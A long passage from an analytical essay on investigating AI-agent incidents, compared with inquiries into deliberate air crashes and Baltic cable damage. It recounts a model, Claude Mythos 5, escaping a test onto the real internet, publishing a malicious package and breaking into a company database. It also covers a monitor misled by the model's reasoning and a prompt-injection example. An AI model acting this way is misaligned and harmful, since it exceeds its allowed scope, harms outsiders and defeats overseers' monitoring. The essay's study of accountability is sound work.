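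On 27 December the NTSB (2022) took what it called "the unusual step" of publishing its comments on its website, and the BEA published its own on 3 January. The NTSB added more comments later in January. AirInsight noted that the final report differed significantly from the earlier draft. Readers could now compare the arguments but not all the evidence. The BEA complained that Ethiopia had removed the parts of the voice transcript that showed the first officer's difficulties.

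The House Transportation Committee could judge Boeing's conduct in a way that Annex 13 investigators could not, although it had no power to convict anyone or award compensation. Its *Final Committee Report* examined Boeing's design decisions and the American regulator's oversight of them, and included a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

### What makes an AI agent go wrong

An AI agent is a product whose design may be faulty, like MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, but like a flight crew it also makes a long series of decisions in response to what it finds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that safety engineers use to study human error. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

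System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for instance, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually, so an investigator looking for one faulty change might have found nothing.

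Contextual factors are the task, the available tools and the information the agent received on a particular occasion. A request may be ambiguous, a tool may give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They are the last step before the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the system and the context.

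Investigators use three kinds of evidence. The first is activity logs, which include the user's prompts and the agent's reasoning text and actions. The second is documentation of the system, which describes how the developer built and configured the agent, along with access to the system so that investigators can test it. The third is information about the agent's tools, including what they allowed the agent to do and any faults they had.

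Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files. The log may show that the agent misread a clear request, which would be a cognitive error. But if the file tool's records show that the tool returned an incomplete list, a more careful agent might have made the same mistake. The documentation might instead reveal a standing instruction to delete old files without asking. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and often a different person to carry it out. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the incident report include some of this information and that developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

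The categories can overlap. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system but also defines the agent's task. A bigger weakness is that none of the three main categories is reserved for the organisation running the agent, although the human-error methods behind the framework start with organisations. A misunderstanding between a developer and its supplier does not fit neatly into any of them, so investigators would also need the organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues describe. Sidhu and colleagues also discuss a classification scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, that labels each suspected technical cause "known" or "potential". Investigators should do the same, since they will rarely be equally sure of every link in a causal chain.

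### The Mythos 5 package as a causal chain

The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package is a good test because Anthropic followed its July account with a much longer assessment in September. By then the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and raised its count of incidents from three to four. The fourth occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

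The September assessment numbers each of Mythos 5's actions. By action 30, the model had reached the real internet using credentials it found inside the exercise. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to publish the package, and it then spent more than a thousand actions trying to open the necessary accounts. Anthropic believes all 15 outside systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's scanner exposed credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

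The table below tests each link in this chain. "Model internals" means the weights, anything that requires running them, and the training records.

| Link | Would the harm have happened without it? | Evidence that would show this | Can outsiders settle it without model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Almost certainly not | Network settings and traffic logs | Yes |
| False statement that there was no internet | Unclear | Reruns with a corrected prompt | No, only that the statement was there |
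| No limits on scope | Probably less likely | Reruns with limits added | No, only that the limits were missing |
| Safeguards switched off | No, but the test could not have run either | The transcript, checked by the missing filters | Yes, if the developer runs the filters |
| Scanner that exposed credentials | The package would still have spread, but without the database intrusion | The security company's records | Yes |
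| Mythos 5's own conduct | No | Transcript, reruns and training records | What it did, but not why |

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is convincing for Mythos 5, which used an open path and did not have to break out. Network records could confirm it, but they would not show why Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other. To learn that, investigators would need candid accounts from staff at both companies. In July Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), so the two companies were examining the misunderstanding separately.

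The effect of the false statement is much harder to judge. It may have encouraged Mythos 5 to treat the real internet as a simulation, as the model repeatedly did in its reasoning text. But Anthropic told Opus 4.7 the same thing, and that model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. The early version of Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders, and it never described its surroundings as simulated. So a model didn't have to believe it was in a simulation to attack. The statement could still have contributed in another way, because an agent that thinks it has no internet access may assume that anything it can reach is part of the exercise.

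The prompt also did not specify which systems Claude could attack. In July Anthropic thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. That now looks a little optimistic, because in later replay experiments, which reran the model from chosen points in the transcript, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect after a few more steps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

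Anthropic leaves its cyberattack filters off during such tests. When it later ran the transcripts through three versions of the filters, each version was triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short chunks of text), by the instructions for the exercise. The filters would have prevented the harm by blocking the test itself, so evaluators can't fix the problem simply by turning them back on.

Monitoring designed for tests is more practical, and Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught this behaviour. One of its after-the-fact monitors, however, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The figure rose to about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning text, because the monitor had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The causes in a chain like this are not independent, since the model's faulty reasoning could also have stopped a safeguard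 from catching it. An outside investigator could check such results by submitting a transcript and getting back a verdict, without learning how the monitor works.

The security company's scanner shows why investigators separate cause from blame. Its exposed credentials made the consequences of the attack worse, so they count as a contributing factor under ICAO's definition. Nobody would blame the company for the attack, but it and others like it would benefit from knowing about the weakness.

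The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", which is right about how Claude reached the internet but doesn't explain what Claude did there. If Mythos 5 had stopped when it saw signs that its surroundings were real, the open connection would have done no harm. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but by September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause", although in Ezell and colleagues' framework the model's own errors are closer to the harm.

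The transcript is enough to show that Mythos 5 searched for money to pay for a phone number, opened accounts and published the package, but the reasons may go back to training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable, and now regards removing the exercises as a mistake that probably contributed to the misconduct.

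To test this, the company took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such exercises. In simulated tests, an AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 was best. The retrained copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. This is fairly good evidence of a contributing factor, though it comes from simulations. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. No outsider could have made the comparison, because it required the partly trained model and the exercises.

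## Disputes over intent in air crash and ship inquiries

The Mythos 5 transcript shows what the model did much more clearly than why it did it. Air and marine investigators have the same difficulty when they suspect that a pilot or ship's crew caused harm on purpose.

Pushing an aircraft's control column forward is an act. It is deliberate if the pilot meant to make the aircraft dive and wasn't, for example, reacting to a false instrument reading. The motive is the pilot's reason for wanting the dive. Investigators may be able to prove the act and leave little doubt that it was deliberate without learning anything about the motive.

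### What the rules require

ICAO's Annex 13 has one short provision on deliberate acts. If investigators know or suspect that "an act of unlawful interference" (a term that covers hijacking and sabotage) was involved, the investigator-in-charge must have the aviation security authorities of the countries concerned informed immediately. The annex doesn't specify whether the safety investigation must then determine intent or give way to the police. Since a cause can be an action, investigators can name a pilot's action as a cause without stating the pilot's intent.

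Countries settle the rest in their own law. In the United States, for example, the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General decides, after consulting the head of the NTSB, that a crime may have caused the crash.

Intent matters even earlier in shipping inquiries, because the IMO's Casualty Investigation Code does not count a deliberate act meant to harm a ship, a person or the environment as a marine casualty. Investigators may therefore have to finish much of their work before they know whether the Code applies.

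The four cases below differ in who ran the inquiry and who had the evidence.

| Case | Who led the safety inquiry | Who held the main evidence | Who had a stake in the answer | Official finding on intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | United States, at Egypt's request | NTSB, Boeing and the US military | Egypt (airline and crew), United States (Boeing) | None |
| SilkAir 185 (1997) | Indonesia | Indonesia | Singapore (airline), United States (Boeing and a supplier) | None, but the NTSB thought the act intentional |
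| China Eastern 5735 (2022) | China | China, with flight data also at the NTSB | China (airline and crew), United States (Boeing) | None published |
| Yi Peng 3 (2024) | China, with a separate Swedish inquiry | China | China (ship), Sweden and its neighbours (cables) | Sweden left the question open |

### EgyptAir flight 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic about 60 miles south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Because the plane came down in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the State of Registry. Egypt asked the United States to take full responsibility for it.

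The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The flight was long enough to need two crews, and about 20 minutes after take-off the relief first officer asked to start his turn at the controls early. Later the captain went to the toilet. About 20 seconds after the cockpit door was used, the relief first officer said quietly, "I rely on God." About a minute later, the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds after that, the throttles moved to idle, and then the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved sharply, putting the aircraft into a dive.

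The relief first officer said the phrase eleven times. The captain returned during the dive and repeatedly asked what was happening. The left and right elevators then moved in opposite directions, which can happen on a 767 when two pilots apply enough opposing force to the controls. The fuel levers for both engines moved to cutoff. The captain asked, "Did you shut the engine(s)?" and then called several times for his colleague to pull with him. The recorders stopped seconds later because the engines no longer powered them.

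The NTSB had strong evidence that the relief first officer's actions caused the dive. The throttles moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, and further than it would have in those conditions. They also moved before the elevators did, so he wasn't reacting to the dive. A pilot has to pull the fuel levers up before they will move, and the captain's surprise when the engines failed to respond suggests that he hadn't moved the levers. Investigators also examined four mechanical failures in depth. None matched the recorded data, and the NTSB believed the pilots could have recovered from any of them.

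The evidence that the relief first officer acted deliberately was less direct. He had not called for help or answered the captain's questions about what was happening. When the captain called for help with the controls, the pitch of his voice was about 65% higher than in routine flight, but the relief first officer's voice showed no significant increase in stress. The NTSB named the relief first officer's "flight control inputs" as the reason for the crash but said it had not determined why he made them. It reached no conclusion about his intent or motive.

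Egypt's civil aviation authority objected to the draft report in a long response, which the NTSB attached to the final version. Egypt argued that a finding of deliberate action made no sense without evidence of a motive, and that the FBI had looked into the man's background and found no evidence of a crime or suicide. It also argued that he had left the cockpit door open, that the captain had never accused him or told him to let go of the controls, and that the elevators had moved only 6 of the available 15 degrees in the nose-down direction. Egypt's investigators said an Egyptian about to do something evil would never use the phrase he had repeated. An early translation, "I place my fate in the hands of God," had made it sound more like a farewell.

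Egypt also proposed a mechanical explanation, citing damaged rivets in the linkage that controls the elevators and unusual damage inside one of the hydraulic actuators that move them. An earlier captain of the same aircraft had disconnected the autopilot after noticing odd movements in the control column, and Egypt suggested that the relief first officer might have done so for the same reason. In March 2001, the crew of an American Airlines 767 had trouble with a stuck elevator while approaching Paris, and mechanics found nothing wrong after landing. According to Learmount, a separate Egyptian analysis of about 200 pages concluded that a failure of two actuators was consistent with the aircraft's known and predicted behaviour.

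This explanation accounts for the autopilot better than for the throttles and fuel levers, so the NTSB had the stronger case on what the relief first officer did. But Egypt's investigators had found a real hazard. They said that inspections of other 767s after they raised the problem found more than 152 defective rivets, and that airlines had to replace 52 of them before the aircraft could fly again. American regulators issued two safety directives. Egypt complained that the NTSB had neglected the rivets because it had settled on a deliberate act within days of recovering the recorders. Even if the rivets had nothing to do with this crash, investigators looking only for evidence of suicide would have missed them.

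Egypt also objected that it couldn't check the evidence against its pilot. The aircraft had reached 0.99 times the speed of sound, but Boeing had validated its data only up to 0.91, so the simulator extrapolated above that speed. Egypt asked for wind-tunnel tests and said Boeing refused to do any specifically for this accident. After noticing radar returns that seemed to converge on the flight, Egypt made 18 requests for radar data and related information. The Americans attributed the returns to interference and refused eight of the requests, saying the data were secret, although Egypt had offered to take any steps needed to protect them. A foreign investigator of an AI incident could likewise have to rely on tests run by the developer without seeing the underlying data.

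Egypt and the United States both had an interest in the outcome. The Egyptian state owned the airline, and a finding of mechanical fault would have been expensive for Boeing. But the order in which the controls moved doesn't depend on those interests. Egypt was right that nobody had shown a motive, and that is a good reason to leave the motive undetermined, as the NTSB did. But the lack of a known motive doesn't show that the pilot never moved the controls.

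### SilkAir flight 185

SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra on 19 December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. The recorders were much less help than in the EgyptAir case. The cockpit voice recorder stopped about six minutes before the flight data recorder, which stopped shortly before the dive, so neither recorded whether anyone put the aircraft into the dive.

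Indonesia led the investigation as the State of Occurrence. Its National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in December 2000 that the technical investigation had found no evidence to explain the crash. The NTSB, which represented the State of Design, disagreed in a letter of comments. It argued that no mechanical failure had caused the crash and that intentional action by a pilot could explain it. The flight path, which investigators had reconstructed from radar and wreckage, was consistent with a pilot holding the nose down. The NTSB thought somebody had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, and that the captain was more likely than the first officer to have caused the dive.

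Indonesia's position was easier to defend here than Egypt's over flight 990. Either a pilot or an electrical fault can stop a recorder, and the wreckage did not show which had happened. The evidence about the captain was equally ambiguous. He had lost money trading shares and his airline had disciplined him, but the same is true of many people who never harm anyone, and the Singapore police found no evidence that he was suicidal.

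A mechanical cause was also plausible. The NTSB had concluded that a valve controlling the rudder probably jammed in an earlier 737 crash, USAir flight 427. In 2004, a Los Angeles jury decided that a defect in this type of valve caused the SilkAir crash, and ordered the valve's American manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, to pay about $44 million to the families of three victims. American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits over damages, so a jury can reach a different conclusion from the safety investigators without having to explain why.

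The United States had a manufacturer and a supplier to protect, and Singapore had an airline. Indonesia had less at stake than either country, but it had little to gain by accusing a neighbour's pilot.

### China Eastern flight 5735

In March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from its cruising altitude of 29,000 feet into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation and still has not published a final report. But the flight data recorder went to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington for analysis. According to KEYT, the agency was involved because Boeing is an American manufacturer.

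The NTSB sent its recorder report to a member of the public on 29 April 2026, in response to a freedom of information request, and posted it online two days later, according to Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*. Annex 13 forbids a country from releasing recorder data without the consent of the country running the investigation. But American law requires the NTSB to release its records of a foreign investigation after two years, even if the other country hasn't finished. The public learned about the data because a second country had a copy and was legally required to publish it.

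Malay Mail (2026) quotes the main finding that the fuel switches on both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" in cruise and that engine speeds fell afterwards. Pilots may cut the fuel when trying to restart a failed engine, but these engines slowed only after the switches had moved. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft dived and rolled through at least 360 degrees. A 737 can glide without power, so the loss of the engines doesn't explain the dive. *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, by Chen and Broderick, reported that the NTSB's analysis had identified no technical fault that would explain it.

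The switches are also hard to move by accident. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, a pilot has to pull each one out before it will move, so the aviation consultant John Cox thought somebody had probably moved them on purpose. The flight data don't show who moved them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) reported that Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thought two people had been fighting over the controls. He noticed that the control wheel had moved back and forth during the roll, and reasoned that someone who only wanted to roll the aircraft would have turned it smoothly. Cox agreed that the movement suggested a struggle but said the evidence was not "totally conclusive".

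The cockpit voice recorder might settle this, because it could show who was in the cockpit and whether anyone objected, but the NTSB did not release any information from it. The flight data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, so it doesn't cover the end of the flight. On current evidence, it is very likely that somebody deliberately cut the fuel and less certain that there was a struggle, and nothing public establishes who cut the fuel or why.

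China has said little in its own defence. Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) reported that the authorities had cited national security, and *NTSB Leak*, on the travel blog One Mile at a Time, quotes their explanation that disclosure "may endanger national security and social stability". A better argument would be that publicity about a pilot's suicide might encourage others to copy it, or that investigators shouldn't accuse a dead person on incomplete evidence. Those would be reasons to leave out details and names, but not to withhold the whole report for four years. Withholding it hasn't protected the crew either, because people now have to guess which of them was responsible.

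China regulates the airline, owns most of it and runs the investigation, so it has a stake at every stage. Its silence also fits a pattern described in *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), in which cases involving security or suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of those that never lead to a full public report. A 2026 amendment to Annex 13 is meant to reduce this problem.

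### The Yi Peng 3 and the Baltic cables

On 17 and 18 November 2024, two communications cables in the Baltic Sea broke, one between Sweden and Lithuania and the other between Finland and Germany. Suspicion soon fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese-flagged bulk carrier that had passed over them. The ship anchored for about five weeks in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. *What the Yi Peng 3 cable-cutting incident reveals about China-Russia relations* (Andersson, Jerdén and von Sydow, 2025) reports that the ship ignored Swedish requests to return to Sweden's waters.

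China, as the flag state, kept control of the investigation. DW's *Swedish police board Chinese ship to observe cables probe* (2024) reports that China invited Swedish police aboard on 19 December to observe its inquiry. Representatives of Finland, Germany and Denmark also boarded. But Sweden's government said Chinese officials had refused its prosecutor access to the ship and crew, according to Lloyd's List's *Yi Peng 3 sails from Danish strait*. The ship left soon afterwards.

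The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) published its own report in April 2025, having worked with very little evidence. The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* says that SHK's investigators could not get the surveillance images or the voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black boxes. They interviewed only a few crew members, with Chinese officials present. China also prohibited them from recording interviews, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025). SHK acknowledged that bad weather had also forced it to rush some of its work.

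SHK found that the ship had dragged its anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles, and there was little dispute about this. SHK considered two explanations for how the anchor had come to be on the seabed.

One explanation was that the crew had released the anchor to damage the cables. The evidence for this includes SHK's finding that the anchor's winch and chain compartment were undamaged, when it might have expected damage if the anchor had broken loose. It is also hard to see how a crew could drag an anchor for so long without noticing, which one expert cited by Lloyd's List (2025) called "highly implausible".

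The other explanation was that the crew had not secured the anchor properly and it had come loose. Dropping an anchor from a moving ship would be a strange method of sabotage, because it endangers the ship and the people working the winch. Jonas Bäckstrand of SHK told Maritime Danmark, in *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3*, that much of the evidence pointed to an accident, but added that anyone who did it deliberately would try to avoid being found out. His warning is fair, but by that reasoning appearing innocent can never clear anyone.

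A third possibility, between these two, is that the anchor came loose by accident and the crew noticed later but carried on, out of carelessness or to avoid trouble. They would then bear some responsibility for the damage to the cables, even though they had not planned it. The voyage data recorder might have helped to distinguish between the three possibilities, because such recorders store a ship's speed, its course and conversations on the bridge.

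Two months later, Sweden suspected another ship, the Vezhen, of damaging a cable between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland, and this time it seized the ship. The Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) explains that investigators questioned people, examined the ship as a crime scene and analysed its recorder. They also had video of the anchor dropping from its bracket. They concluded that the cause was bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship, not sabotage. Sweden released the ship about a week after the incident.

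The Vezhen's crew benefited from the access that China refused in the Yi Peng 3 case. If the Yi Peng 3's crew were innocent, the missing recorder may have deprived them of the best proof of it. A developer that withholds its records after an AI incident takes a similar risk, because outsiders will often assume the records would have shown something worse.

China had an interest in protecting a Chinese ship from an accusation of sabotage. Sweden had an interest in finding out who had damaged its cables, and some politicians had already called the incident sabotage. To its credit, SHK still didn't treat China's lack of cooperation as evidence of guilt.

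### What it takes to prove a motive

A safety investigation can make a finding on intent without deciding whether anyone is guilty of a crime. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in its safety report that he had acted deliberately and had planned to kill himself.

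The recorders on that flight showed that the co-pilot had selected the descent and kept the door locked. They also showed that he had briefly selected a very low altitude several times on the previous flight, apparently as a rehearsal. But the evidence of his state of mind came largely from outside the aircraft. He had a history of depression, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Police can normally obtain this kind of evidence more easily than safety investigators can, and prosecutors in France and Germany were running their own inquiries.

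In this case the motive mattered for prevention. The BEA recommended clearer rules on when doctors may breach confidentiality to protect the public, a recommendation that would have made little sense if a faulty autopilot had caused the crash. But investigators don't always need to know why someone acted. In April 2000, during the EgyptAir investigation, the NTSB recommended putting cameras in cockpits to record the controls and the actions of everyone present. Such cameras would help investigators whether a crash was deliberate, accidental or disputed.

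An AI agent's transcript serves the purpose of both the flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder on an aircraft. Crash investigators can also learn about a pilot's state of mind from medical and bank records and from interviews with family. For an agent, the nearest equivalents are its training history and its behaviour when investigators run it again.

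## What it means to say that an AI system intended something

Crash investigators who ask whether a pilot dived on purpose are asking about one person's intentions. After an AI incident, questions about intent can concern what a user or attacker wanted, what the developer's staff wanted or knowingly risked, or whether the model itself acted for a goal. Investigators need different evidence for each question, and courts can act only on the intentions of people and companies.

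### Whose intent?

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm caused by agents according to the operator's intent. A benign operator may misconfigure an agent or give it too much access, whereas a malicious one deploys it to cause harm. The agent's actions can look the same from outside in both cases, so investigators need the operator's prompts, account records and messages. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a model's training will often make it refuse a malicious request. A user who writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around that training, presumably expected a refusal, but safety testers write jailbreaks too. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may never have had an account, and the page may be the only evidence.

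Investigators can find evidence about the developer's staff in test results, risk assessments, internal messages and records of who approved what. Their evidence about the model comes from the transcript, the training history and replays.

As Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system is legally just property, so nobody can sue it, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI personhood. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that such entities have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

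The model's own goal still matters for preventing a repeat. It can also matter in court, as evidence of what the people who deployed the model should have expected.

### The legal grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, a template for American states' criminal laws, defines four mental states. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, they were meant to replace vaguer words such as "maliciously". New Jersey and other states use them. The table lists the mental states from most to least blameworthy. Its example of a bomb on a plane comes from LawShelf, which provides online law courses.

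| Grade | State of mind | Everyday example | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | A woman bombs a plane to kill two of its passengers | An engineer tells an agent to break into a rival's database |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the result will follow | She also kills the other 98 people on board, whose deaths she didn't seek | An engineer has an agent overload a shared server, knowing that other customers will lose service |
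| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | A driver races past a school as the children leave | A manager who has seen agents escape from similar tests approves another without monitoring |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it | A driver reverses without looking and hits a cyclist | Staff never check whether a "closed" test network is closed |

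Other countries draw the line between intention and recklessness differently. Austrian law, which might apply in the wiki case, treats people as acting intentionally if they seriously think a harm is possible and accept it. An American court might call the same state of mind recklessness.

Few developers want their agents to attack strangers, so most cases against them would depend on whether they were reckless or negligent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy a system rather than at the moment of harm. In 50 trials, they gave an agent a programming task and kept breaking things in its environment. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, it becomes harder for a company to say it didn't know agents were so persistent. The task was harmless, so the experiment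 supports the claim that companies should expect persistence but provides little evidence about whether agents will do harm.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) offers a way to separate recklessness from negligence. A company is reckless if it deploys a system it knows to be unreliable or uses one for high-stakes work without validation, and negligent if it fails to build the checks that would have revealed a flaw. If a company deliberately avoids learning about a problem, courts can treat it as having known, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. Courts have also combined what several employees knew when deciding what a company knew, which would matter if one team knew that a network was open and another knew how the model behaved.

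Users are harder to hold responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence requires foreseeable harm, and someone who gives an agent an ordinary task may not foresee a crime. That defense will weaken as agents' misconduct becomes common knowledge.

### A test that does not depend on consciousness

People often predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that is the best way to predict what it will do. Taking this stance doesn't require deciding whether the system is conscious.

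Two papers turn this idea into a test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the thought that an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this. Suppose an agent did *a* and could have done *b*. It intended outcome *o* if

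U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*, with *o* guaranteed)

U is the value the agent expects, given its own beliefs and preferences. If guaranteeing *o* would make the alternative *b* at least as good as *a*, then the agent chose *a* in order to get *o*. An agent may have several reasons, so *o* can be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that meets this condition. Otherwise any side effect could count as intended if it were included in the set with a real goal.

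For example, suppose an agent in a security exercise is looking for a secret file. It can stop, or it can publish a malicious software package that will get it the file but also infect outsiders' computers. The agent values the file at 10 points and the effort of publishing at minus 1. The table compares three agents that value the infection differently.

| Agent | Value of infection | Publish | Stop | Stop, file guaranteed | Stop, infection guaranteed | Stop, both guaranteed | Intended |
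|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | File |
| Reluctant | −3 | 6 | 0 | 10 | −3 | 7 | File |
| Hostile | +5 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | File and infection |

All three agents publish the package. The indifferent and reluctant agents would stop if they already had the file, so they intended only to get the file. For the hostile agent, stopping would be as good as publishing if both outcomes were already assured, but not if only one were, so it intended both.

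An agent also intends the means to its goal. Suppose it could reach the file only with a password that the package would steal from an outsider. If it already had the password, it would have no reason to publish the package. It therefore intended the theft, even though it wanted the password only to reach the file.

The test corresponds to purpose in criminal law but not to knowledge. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car would have survived, but a court could find that he destroyed it knowingly. Investigators therefore also need to know how likely the agent thought the harm was. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately, by how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative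 would have, and reduce it if the alternative was burdensome.

The two papers differ on outcomes that an agent can't control. For example, a video app might benefit most when a viewer falls asleep with it running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the app can intend the sleeping viewer to keep "watching" even if it has no way to make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues avoid this by counting only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect. Both approaches depend on how investigators describe the event. If they treat "opened the database" and "exposed customers' data" as a single outcome, they may find that an agent intended the exposure when it only needed the database open.

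Ward and colleagues also offer a version that needs no access to the model's internals. Investigators arrange for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does, then see whether its behaviour changes. This appeals to outsiders, but it strictly matches the original definition only for an agent that always picks its best option, however the circumstances change. Language models don't quite do this, and small changes of wording can affect their behaviour. In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence named the explosive, so it may simply have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user.

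### Hard cases

A model may say it believes its target is simulated. Suppose an agent expects to gain 9 points from publishing, but would lose 30 if it infected real people's computers and nothing if the computers were simulated. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that they are real, publishing is worth 9 − 3 = 6, so it publishes. At 90%, publishing is worth 9 − 27 = −18, so it doesn't. An agent that doesn't care whether the computers are real publishes either way. Both agents could say they believe the target is simulated, so investigators have to change what the agent believes to tell them apart.

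In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now thinks the incidents differed. An unreleased research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet and stopped its attack once it realised its mistake, although later replays suggest that its stopping was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. The model was mistaken about whether it had permission, and an agent that cared about permission would have checked.

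Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that explains away every warning sign may really hold the false belief, and a test based on its own beliefs will then excuse it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without reading the warnings by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. Applied to the agent that put the risk at 10% when the evidence supported 90%, this raises its degree of blame from 0.1 to 0.9, assuming that stopping carried no risk and was no more burdensome for it than continuing. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's conduct reckless, meaning that it was ready to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Criminal recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so Anthropic's description shouldn't be read as a legal finding.

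In another kind of case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an unwitting person, and Mukherjee and Chang apply this doctrine to AI. If the agent would not have sent the contacts if the stranger already had them, it intended to send them. It may still have thought that the user wanted this, so investigators should also check whether it complies when the text is clearly labelled as coming from a stranger. If it does, correcting its mistake about the source won't be enough. The developer's fault depends on whether staff knew about the weakness or only should have known.

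Many copies of a model may also act together, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. If any one of them had stopped, the attack would probably have continued, so each copy's share of the blame looks tiny. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same problem with fishermen who together wipe out a fish stock. They suggest also judging the group as a single agent, which could have acted differently. This makes even more sense for copies with identical weights than for fishermen, but the copies may have had different information. Perhaps one knew that the target was real while another carried out the attack without knowing. Investigators would then have to trace what information the copies passed to each other before attributing a shared intention to the group.

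### Should investigators drop intent?

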